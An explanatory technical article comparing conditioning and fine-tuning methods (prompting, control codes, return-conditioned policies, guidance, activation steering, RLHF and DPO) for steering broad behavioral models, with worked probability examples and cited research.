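# Conditioning versus fine-tuning as ways to steer a broad behavioral model

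## What does it mean to condition a broad behavioral model, and what does it mean to fine-tune it?

A broad behavioral model is a machine-learning model trained to imitate the varied behavior in a large dataset, good and bad, before anyone selects one behavior to keep. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start out this way. Developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text by people who differ in skill, honesty and purpose. A robot or game-playing program can start out the same way if its developers train it to predict the next action in recordings of expert, middling and random behavior.

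Conditioning a broad behavioral model means changing its input to select a behavior, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning it means training it further, which changes the weights, until the preferred behavior becomes the default.

Removing bad behavior from the training data can also remove knowledge the model needs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a coding assistant needs to know common programming mistakes in order to correct them, though it should write code like the best programmers in its data. They also note that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject.

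(A similar phrase, "behavioral foundation model", has a stricter meaning. Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2025), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, reserve it for an agent that can produce a near-optimal policy for any reward function someone hands it, with no further training. A model that merely imitates would not qualify.)

### Three writers

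A model could be trained on a programming help site where three writers each wrote a third of the answers. A careful writer tests code before posting it, a careless one forgets edge cases, and a hostile one plants bugs on purpose. The answers have no author labels. Given only a question, the model reproduces this mixture, so about a third of its answers contain deliberate bugs. The task is to make the model write like the careful writer.

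Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a model much like this one, with three kinds of author. The first held one set of propositions true, the second held another set, and the third held both, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 short documents with no author labels. Each document the network generated tended to stick with one author's beliefs, even though the collection as a whole contained contradictions. Halfway through a document, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the author with 98 percent accuracy. Predicting the next proposition well requires inferring who is writing, which the network had learned to do, and conditioning works by changing that inference.

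### Some vocabulary

Much of the literature comes from reinforcement learning, which trains programs by scoring what they do. For a program in a maze, the *state* is its current situation, such as the junction where it stands. An *action* is something it can do there, such as taking the left corridor. The *reward* is a number that the environment gives at each step, say −1 until the program reaches the exit. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, or over the rest of one, so a three-step walk to the exit has a return of −3. A *policy* gives each action a probability in each state, such as 0.7 for going left at this junction. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is usually one score for the finished answer.

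The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far a steered policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model before steering:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible outputs. The divergence is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-two logarithms. Suppose no two of the three writers ever produce the same answer. If steering turns the equal mixture into a model that always writes like the careful one, the divergence is ln 3, about 1.10 nats or 1.58 bits. If the steered model writes like the careful one 90 percent of the time and like each of the others 5 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.70 nats. The divergence is infinite if the steered model can produce an output that the reference model cannot.

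### Steering with the weights fixed

The simplest condition is an instruction, such as "Answer with code you have tested." Instructions also depend the most on earlier training, because to a model that has only learned to continue text, an instruction is more text to continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with several more requests for stories, which would be a plausible continuation of a page of writing exercises.

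Examples in the context avoid this problem. If a few of the careful writer's answers appear above the question, the most likely continuation is another answer of the same kind. The effect resembles ordinary inference from evidence. If 60 percent of the careful writer's answers include a test, against 10 percent for each of the others, one example with a test moves the odds from 1:1:1 to 6:1:1, raising the careful writer's probability to 75 percent. A second such example, if independent of the first, moves the odds to 36:1:1, or about 95 percent. But a condition can only separate behaviors that differ in the feature it mentions, so if the hostile writer also includes tests 60 percent of the time to appear careful, no number of examples with tests can raise the careful writer's probability above one half.

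Real models follow this arithmetic loosely at best. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations*, a comparison of adaptation methods, that prompting results vary with the phrasing and even with the order of the examples, which should not affect the odds.

Developers can also build the condition into the training data. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) put a control code in front of every training sequence to mark where the text came from, such as Wikipedia or product reviews. With the reviews code, a user could also specify a star rating. On the help site, the code might be the author's name.

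A target score does the same job for actions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a network on recordings in which each state came with the return that followed it. To use the network, one types in a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. In one demonstration they trained only on random walks through a small graph, scored like the maze above. Asked for the highest return, the model produced shortest paths, though nobody had shown it an expert. (Where outcomes depend on luck, asking for a high score can go badly wrong.)

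Guidance strengthens the effect of a condition that the model follows too weakly. The model makes one prediction with the condition and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) applies this to policies conditioned on *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the reference policy's usual behavior in the same state. Without guidance, these policies often chose actions with a lower advantage than requested.

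Activation steering changes the model's internal activations while it runs, rather than its input. Usually, one runs the model on contrasting prompts, takes the difference between the resulting activations, and adds that difference at chosen layers during generation. In a crude version of this, Andreas started his network from the average internal state for the first kind of author, and 89 percent of what it generated fitted that author, while the rest fitted the author who believed everything.

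### Steering by changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning continues the original training on better data. Developers collect answers written in the careful writer's manner, train the model to predict them, and stop before it forgets too much of what it learned earlier.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces demonstrations with judgments, which helps when people can recognize a good answer more easily than they can write one. People compare the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that predict their choices. In the usual formula, the prediction depends only on the gap between two scores. A gap of 2 means that people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88 percent of the time. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

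That last step needs a limit on how far the model moves from the original. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. Their reward model judged style, and they expected that a policy trained on its score alone would drift into incoherent text, where the scores were no longer meaningful.

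Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same kind of comparisons but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, the update makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger steps where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The formula keeps the reference policy, so training still discourages the model from moving too far from it.

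### What each method costs, and how to undo it

| Method | Data | Compute | Access | To undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | None | A slightly longer input | Text input | Delete it |
| Examples in context | A handful of examples | A longer input, up to the context limit | Text input | Delete them |
| Control code or target score | Labels throughout the training data | Mostly spent in training | The input of a model trained this way | Change the code or score |
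| Guidance | The same labels | About two predictions per step | The model's raw predictions | Switch it off |
| Activation steering | Typically contrasting prompts | Small | The model's internals | Stop adding the vector |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | A training run | The weights | Reload the old weights |
| RLHF | Comparisons, usually demonstrations too | Several models, with sampling during training | The weights | Reload the old weights |
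| DPO | Preference pairs | A training run plus a reference model | The weights | Reload the old weights |

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 using about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons, and another 31,000, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second) and reinforcement learning took 60. Training GPT-3 originally had taken 3,640. At that scale, fine-tuning used less than 2 percent of the original compute, but still far more than conditioning the model by typing a sentence.

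A developer who kept a copy of the original weights can easily undo fine-tuning by reloading them. Undoing it is harder for someone who has only the tuned model, and Ostermann and colleagues accordingly class fine-tuning as hard to reverse. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this problem by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, which the developer can detach if it has stayed separate. Prompt tuning falls between conditioning and fine-tuning, since it uses training to find the best input vectors for a model whose weights never change.

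### Where the selection happens

Conditioning depends on training, because a model has to learn to respond to the condition. Keskar and colleagues trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model with its codes in place, which took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. A plain language model learns to respond to context through ordinary next-token training, but it usually needs fine-tuning to follow instructions reliably.

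InstructGPT, a model from Ouyang and colleagues, shows how conditioning and fine-tuning interact. Labelers preferred its largest version to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, but only 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt, so prompting provided some of the same benefit as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the model more responsive to instructions in the prompt, including harmful ones. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of equal size.

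Conditioning leaves all three writers available after training, and someone chooses among them each time the model runs. With fine-tuning, the developer chooses once, through demonstrations or comparisons (InstructGPT's came from about 40 contractors), and every later user starts from the result.

### A short history

Researchers trained agents on human comparisons before they applied the method to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, fitted a reward function to their choices, and trained a policy on it. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviors such as a backflip. In September 2019, Keskar and colleagues released their control codes for conditioning a large language model, and Ziegler and colleagues used human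 comparisons to fine-tune a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. When they tuned it for style with only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred its text to the original model's 86 percent of the time.

Conditioning on reward arrived three months later, in several papers at once. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed a method that takes a desired reward and a time limit as inputs and outputs actions, whereas standard reinforcement learning predicts rewards. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, made it work in practice. They defined an action's probability by counting how often it came first in recorded stretches that began in the same state and earned exactly the requested return in the requested time. If seven in ten of those stretches began with a left turn, the agent turns left with probability 0.7. A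 neural network estimates the probabilities for cases that nobody recorded.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, independently arrived at much the same idea. They observed that a mediocre run is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre score, so every recording is useful for training. They also had to design the network so that it could not ignore the target, and they conceded that their results were still significantly worse than those of the best reinforcement learning methods.

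Decision Transformer popularized the idea in 2021, and one of its tests has the same structure as the three-writer problem without the hostile writer. Half of the training data for a simulated walking robot came from an expert, and half came from a policy about a third as good. On a scale where the expert scores 100, plain imitation of the mixture scored 36.6, while imitation conditioned on a high target return scored 108.1.

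### What to compare

Ostermann and colleagues judge adaptation methods on eight criteria, including cost and reversibility. The harder disputes over conditioning and fine-tuning concern performance. *Control* is how reliably and how finely the output matches the request. It covers whether the model writes like the careful writer 89 percent of the time or 99.9 percent, and whether a user can ask for something between the careful writer and the careless one. *Retained capability* is what the model can still do after steering, such as spotting the careless writer's bugs in someone else's code when it no longer writes them itself. *Robustness* is whether the chosen behavior persists when the question is unlike anything in the training data, or when a user pastes in a page of the hostile writer's work and asks for more.

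## Do conditioning and preference fine-tuning aim at the same distribution?

In their ideal forms, both methods multiply each output's probability under the reference policy by a weight, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. For preference fine-tuning, the weight is an exponential of the reward. For conditioning, it is the probability that the output meets the condition. The two methods aim at the same distribution exactly when these weights are proportional. Real training and sampling only approximate these ideal forms.

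Below, $x$ is a complete reply to some fixed prompt, and $y$ is a condition that a reply may or may not meet.

### Where the exponential comes from

Suppose a model gives one of three replies to a question. It gives a bad reply with probability 0.70, a fair one with probability 0.25 and a good one with probability 0.05. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the mean reward is 0.35.

RLHF with the usual penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

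$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference policy, and $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence. Since $r(x)=\beta\log\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, the two sums merge into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, fixes that and defines the tilted distribution:

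$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the tilted distribution is the unique optimum.

With $\beta=1$, the exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the original probabilities gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to 1.75. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The mean reward rises to 0.81, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.25 nats.

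The bad reply is still the most likely one, even though the optimization succeeded perfectly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, explain this with log-odds. For any two replies,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}$$

The bad reply starts 1.03 nats ahead of the fair one, and the reward reduces that lead by only 1 nat. The fair reply comes out ahead only if $\beta$ is below about 0.97.

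### The same formula as Bayes' rule

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted distribution as a posterior, with the reference policy as the prior. The evidence is an imaginary yes-or-no event, "this output is optimal", whose probability given $x$ is $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$. A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. This requirement loses no generality, because subtracting the same constant from every reward changes $Z$ but not $\pi^*$.

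In the example, subtracting 2 from each reward turns the likelihoods into 0.14, 0.37 and 1. These could be the probabilities that a judge approves the bad, fair and good replies. If you learn only that the judge approved, Bayes' rule gives the same 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Halving $\beta$ squares the likelihoods, as if two independent judges had both approved.

The identity is exact, but the judge is hypothetical. The developer implicitly sets the probability that a bad reply would count as "optimal" by choosing a reward scale and a $\beta$, rather than by measuring it.

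The Bayesian reading separates the choice of target from the method for reaching it. Korbak and colleagues point out that filtering samples can also approach the posterior, without any training. In the example, one could draw replies from the unchanged model and keep each with the probability that the judge would approve it. The kept replies follow the tilted distribution exactly, though it takes about four draws to get each one. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak treats RLHF as one special case of matching a model to a chosen target distribution.

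### Conditioning and guidance

For conditioning, Bayes' rule is the definition:

$$p(x\mid y)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the reference policy, and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that reply $x$ meets the condition. If $p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(r(x)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty, conditioning and KL-penalized fine-tuning aim at the same distribution. Conversely, given a condition, fine-tuning with the reward $r(x)=\beta\log p(y\mid x)$ aims at the conditional distribution $p(x\mid y)$.

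Guidance raises the likelihood to a power $w$:

$$p_w(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^w\;\propto\;p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x\mid y)^w$$

Setting $w=0$ gives the reference policy, and $w=1$ gives ordinary conditioning. Higher values exaggerate the condition's effect. The form on the right needs only the model's predictions with and without the condition, so it doesn't require a separately trained judge. If the likelihood is an exponential of reward, $w$ plays the same role as $1/\beta$, so guidance with $w=2$ has the same target as fine-tuning with half the $\beta$ that matches $w=1$.

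Many useful conditions are hard, meaning that each output either meets them or does not. For example, conditioning on "reward of at least 1" removes the bad reply and rescales the probabilities of the others, giving 0, 0.83 and 0.17.

| Target | Bad | Fair | Good | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
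| Tilt, β ≈ 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.17 | 0.71 |
| Tilt, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Condition on reward ≥ 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Reward alone, no KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 |

The hard condition preserves the relative probabilities of the replies that pass, whatever their rewards, so the fair reply is still five times as likely as the good one. The conditioned policy gives the good reply less often than the mild tilt with $\beta=1$ does. It is also 1.20 nats from the reference, whereas a tilt with $\beta\approx 0.62$ reaches the same mean reward of 1.17 at 0.71 nats. With $\beta=1$, the conditioned policy scores −0.04 on the fine-tuning objective, worse than the unchanged model's 0.35.

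With finite rewards and positive $\beta$, the tilt cannot reduce the bad reply's probability to zero. If the bad reply contains a planted bug, a 13 percent chance of producing it may be far too high, regardless of the mean reward.

Each target minimizes KL divergence from the reference under a different constraint. A tilt has the lowest divergence among policies with a given mean reward above the reference's, while the conditioned policy has the lowest among those that never give the bad reply. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. A hard condition suits that requirement because it preserves the relative probabilities of all clean replies.

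### Direct preference optimization has the same target

DPO uses the tilted distribution in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues solve its formula for the reward:

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

The obstacle is $Z$, a sum over every possible reply. But $Z$ cancels in the gap between two rewards, which is all that the usual formula for human comparisons (the Bradley–Terry model) needs. The probability that people prefer $x_1$ to $x_2$ becomes

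$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score gap into a probability. DPO puts the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons. In the example, people should prefer the fair reply to the bad one 73 percent of the time, and the good one to the bad one 88 percent of the time. With $\beta=1$, the only policy that predicts both figures is the tilted one: 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

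This equivalence requires a policy that can represent the target. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), RLHF and DPO share a solution when the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the optimum, though they reach it by different paths. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of how DPO can fail when the policy is too limited. The policy starts out equally likely to choose responses A, B and C, which have rewards 2, 3 and 1. It has one adjustable parameter, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises the parameter to fit the preference for A. This makes B, the best response, less likely, and the mean reward falls below its starting value even though the data contain no noise. RLHF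 with an exact optimizer and the true reward cannot lose reward in this way, because it can always leave the model unchanged.

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF also diverge whenever the tilted distribution still favors the less preferred reply. That seems too strong. In the three-reply example, the bad reply remains more probable than the fair one, yet DPO still recovers the right probabilities if the bad reply wins 27 percent of the comparisons. Their theorem assumes each pair has one fixed winner. With such data, no finite reward gap fits, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the loser's probability approaches zero, so the outcome depends on when training stops. This is a practical problem because real datasets often contain only one judgment per pair, even though the identity holds.

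### One token at a time

The tilted distribution covers whole replies, but a language model picks one token at a time. To sample from the target exactly, the model has to look ahead:

$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\exp(r(x)/\beta)\mid x_{\le t}\right]$$

The last factor is the average of the exponentiated reward over all the ways the reference policy might finish the reply. Reinforcement learning trains the weights to approximate this average, using only a score given at the end of the reply.

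Ordinary conditioning does not have this problem in principle. A model trained on labeled text learns the probability of each token given the label and the preceding text, and the product of these probabilities is $p(x\mid y)$. This argument fails for guidance applied at each token unless $w$ is 0 or 1.

Suppose the bad and good replies both begin with "Restart", while the fair one begins with "Check". Let $y$ be the imaginary judge's approval, and set $w=2$. Applied to whole replies, guidance gives the probabilities in the table for $\beta=0.5$, which are 0.13 for the bad reply, 0.35 for the fair one and 0.52 for the good one. "Restart" should therefore come first 65 percent of the time. Applied one token at a time, guidance picks "Restart" only 45 percent of the time, and the final probabilities are 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36. The good reply's probability falls by almost a third because, at the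 first word, guidance squares the average likelihood of approval over the replies that begin with "Restart". Most of these are bad, so the good reply gets less weight than it would if its own likelihood were squared.

(All of this also assumes that the model chooses everything in $x$. Where chance supplies part of the sequence, Bayes' rule reweights the chance events too, and no policy can do that.)

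### Guidance in diffusion models

Most of the theory of guidance concerns diffusion models, which generate images or robot actions by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the network estimates the direction in which the probability of the noisy sample rises fastest. Guidance adjusts these estimates rather than whole samples.

This matches the formula for $p_w$ at the final, noiseless step but not at earlier steps. Adding noise averages over nearby samples, and raising an average to a power is not the same as averaging the powers, as with the first word of a reply. The guided steps therefore do not lead to the intended distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved this for both standard samplers, one random and one deterministic. They also found that, in the limit of many small steps, random sampling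 with guidance is equivalent to alternating between ordinary conditional denoising and a correction that sharpens the sample.

The error can be large. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies mixtures simple enough to analyze exactly. As guidance grows stronger, samples concentrate near the edge of the region that the condition allows. If the network's estimates have any error, strong enough guidance pushes samples out of that region, which may explain why heavily guided images look distorted. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the problem extends to discrete data such as text. When a model generates samples by filling in masked tokens, they depart from the tilted distribution at every positive guidance strength, though only slightly at low ones.

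Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived an exact formula for a case with several clusters. They modeled the conditional distribution as a group of bell curves and the unconditional one as a single broad bell curve, on the grounds that unconditional models capture less detail. In this setting, guidance magnifies whatever distinguishes each cluster from the overall average, and it draws samples toward the single point the model would produce if it started from zero noise. The pull is limited, so the samples never collapse completely onto that point. Both effects also appeared in large pretrained image models.

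A hard condition, where $p(y\mid x)$ is always 0 or 1, gives a simple test of whether a sampler follows the formula. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so $w$ should have no effect. In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) used such a condition to improve policies for control tasks and found that changing $w$ still improved performance. This is probably because the condition is hard only for finished actions. For a half-denoised action, the probability of meeting the condition lies between 0 and 1, so $w$ can have an effect.

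### Training that stops short

Fine-tuning reaches its target distribution $\pi^*$ only if the optimization is perfect and runs to completion. Before then, the objective is below its maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, but we can't tell from this number which outputs have the wrong probabilities.

Stopping early does not generally produce a milder tilt. Suppose the three-reply policy has one adjustable score per reply, and we take a small step of ordinary gradient ascent. Each score changes in proportion to the reply's current probability times the gap between its reward and the mean reward. Relative to the bad reply's score, the fair reply's score rises by 0.41 and the good reply's by 0.33 per unit of step size, whereas a tilt would raise the good reply's score twice as much as the fair one's. Early training therefore mostly raises the probability of better replies that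 the model already gives often.

The objective also only slightly penalizes a policy for dropping answers that the target includes. A policy that drops a tenth of the target's probability and rescales the rest scores only about $0.105\,\beta$ below the optimum, so a chatbot could lose many of its rarer good answers with little effect on its score. Once it stops producing an answer, reinforcement learning on its own samples gives it no feedback that would restore that answer. Some methods minimize the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\,\pi)$, which is infinite if the policy drops anything that the target includes. Korbak and colleagues report that one of them, generative distributional control, gets results comparable to KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

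Optimization can also fail outright, and a formula for the optimum does not describe a run that diverged. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) swept training settings with a 7-billion-parameter model. Of the RLHF runs, 37 percent diverged, and only 15 percent ended with a higher reward than they started with. The sweeps deliberately covered poor settings, and the paper promotes a rival method, so a well-tuned system should do much better.

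### Without the KL penalty

If $\beta$ is zero, the reference policy drops out of the objective and matters only as a starting point. The best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward reply. In the example, it always gives the good reply, with a mean reward of 2 and a KL divergence of 3.00 nats. If several replies tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good, so the objective doesn't favor keeping them all.

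Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. They list earlier work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which models trained on reward alone became less fluent and less varied. They argue that keeping a full distribution is useful even in translation, where one might want only the best output, because the model can also represent uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often a poor one.

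If the reward is 1 for passing replies and 0 for failing ones, the tilted distribution approaches the original distribution conditioned on passing as $\beta$ goes to zero. All passing replies have the same reward, so any positive penalty, however small, keeps them in their original proportions. With exactly zero penalty, those proportions are no longer guaranteed.

### Prompts, activations and weights

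Separately from the question of target distributions, theorists have studied whether prompts, activation steering and weight changes amount to the same operation inside the model.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a prompt as evidence and a steering vector as a change to the prior. They asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about statements that fit some persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They varied the number of examples in the context, $N$, and the strength of the steering vector, $m$, and fitted the log-odds of an answer in character with

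$$\log\text{odds}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial leaning, and $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The effects of the two interventions add, as reward and reference policy do in a tilt. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. The exponent departs from standard Bayesian updating, in which independent examples add evidence in proportion to $N$. The model's log-odds grow more slowly than that. The formula also fails when the steering is strong, and steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

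Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, connect activation steering to fine-tuning instead. A layer that turns an activation $h$ into $Wh+b$ becomes, after any of these interventions,

$$(W+m_1\Delta W)\,h+(b+m_2\Delta b)$$

A steering vector changes only a layer's bias $b$, so it adds the same amount to every activation. LoRA or direct fine-tuning changes the weights $W$, so its effect depends on the input. This description is exact for one layer, but it does not cover prompts or imply that the methods produce the same outputs. In a test of psychopathic answers on Gemma-2-9B, the unsteered model scored 50 percent, and a vector made from the difference between average activations raised that to only 53 percent. Trained vectors reached 97 to 99 percent, close to the 100 percent of direct weight changes. In this test, the method used to find the change mattered more than whether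 the change was to $W$ or $b$.

There is an exact link between prompts and weights too, though it is narrower than it sounds. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a context on a transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, equals that of a small change to the block's weights. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the result to whole models of current designs. If the context changes a layer's input from $z$ to $z_C$, the model can do without the context if its weights change by

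$$\Delta W=\frac{W(z_C-z)\,z^{\top}}{\|z\|^2}$$

along with a correction to the block's output. In a test on Gemma 3, the patched model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with it, when computed at 32-bit precision. But each patch works for one particular input vector, so the program has to compute a new one for every token. Ordinary fine-tuning finds a single change that has to work for all inputs, and the theorem does not provide one.

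The conversion also works in the other direction. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) turned weight updates into steering prompts for an unmodified model, with almost the same accuracy. This conversion, too, is specific to one update and one input.

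## Why does asking for a high return fail when outcomes depend on luck?

A high return can come from luck as well as good decisions. A model trained to predict actions from returns learns which actions preceded each return in its data, and some of those actions were bad choices that happened to turn out well. If someone later asks for the same return, the model repeats those choices, but they may not turn out well again.

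Fine-tuning against a reward avoids this problem because it averages over an action's possible outcomes. When chance affects those outcomes, conditioning and fine-tuning can therefore lead to very different policies, even with the same data and rewards.

### What the model learns

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, analyze Decision Transformer and its relatives as one family. Training goes through recorded episodes and minimizes

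$$L(\pi)=-\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t,\,g(\tau))$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode, $g(\tau)$ is its return, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The loss falls when the network gives more probability to the recorded action, given the state and the return the episode eventually earned. The loss does not rank a return of 10 above a return of 2. A preference for high returns enters only when someone later chooses a target return.

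(Decision Transformer pairs each state with the return still to come, rather than with the total. The formula covers this case if the state includes the rewards so far.)

When the model runs, the program subtracts each reward from the target return, so a reward of 3 lowers a target of 10 to 7. A loss of 15 would raise the same target to 25, so after bad luck the program asks the model for a higher return.

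With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the policy matches the true frequencies in the data. By Bayes' rule, these are

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

In this section, $\beta$ is the policy that collected the data, not the coefficient on the KL divergence. $P(g\mid s,a)$ is the probability that an episode ends with return $g$ after action $a$ in state $s$, if $\beta$ chooses every later action. The denominator is the same for every action, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities.

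This is the usual form of conditioning, a reference policy multiplied by a likelihood. But the likelihood is for one exact return, so the formula leaves out an action's other outcomes. Suppose two actions each lead to a return of 10 one time in ten. The rest of the time, the first returns 9 and the second returns -1,000. If the two actions are equally common in the data, a model asked for 10 chooses them equally often.

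### A sure payment and two gambles

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with one decision and three actions. A large gamble wins 5 or loses 15 with equal probability, averaging −5. A small gamble wins 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, averaging −2.5. A safe action always pays 1. The data come from a policy that picks each action a third of the time.

The safe action always produces a return of 1, and the small gamble produces it half the time. So among the recordings with a return of 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third show the gamble. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gambles a third of the time when someone asks it for 1, and it earns

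$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

on average. The other possible requests do worse:

| Requested return | Large gamble | Small gamble | Safe action | Average earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5.0 |
| 1 | 0% | 33% | 67% | −0.17 |
| −6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | −2.5 |
| −15 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −5.0 |

Asking for 5, the highest return in the data, does worse than choosing at random, which earns about −2.17. Asking for −15, the lowest return, has the same effect, because only the large gamble produces either result. More data would not help, because the model already has the right frequencies and the mistake is using them as a policy.

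KL-penalized fine-tuning does much better with the same information. It weights each action by the exponential of its average reward. With a penalty of 1 per nat, it would choose the safe action about 97 percent of the time and earn an average reward of about 0.88.

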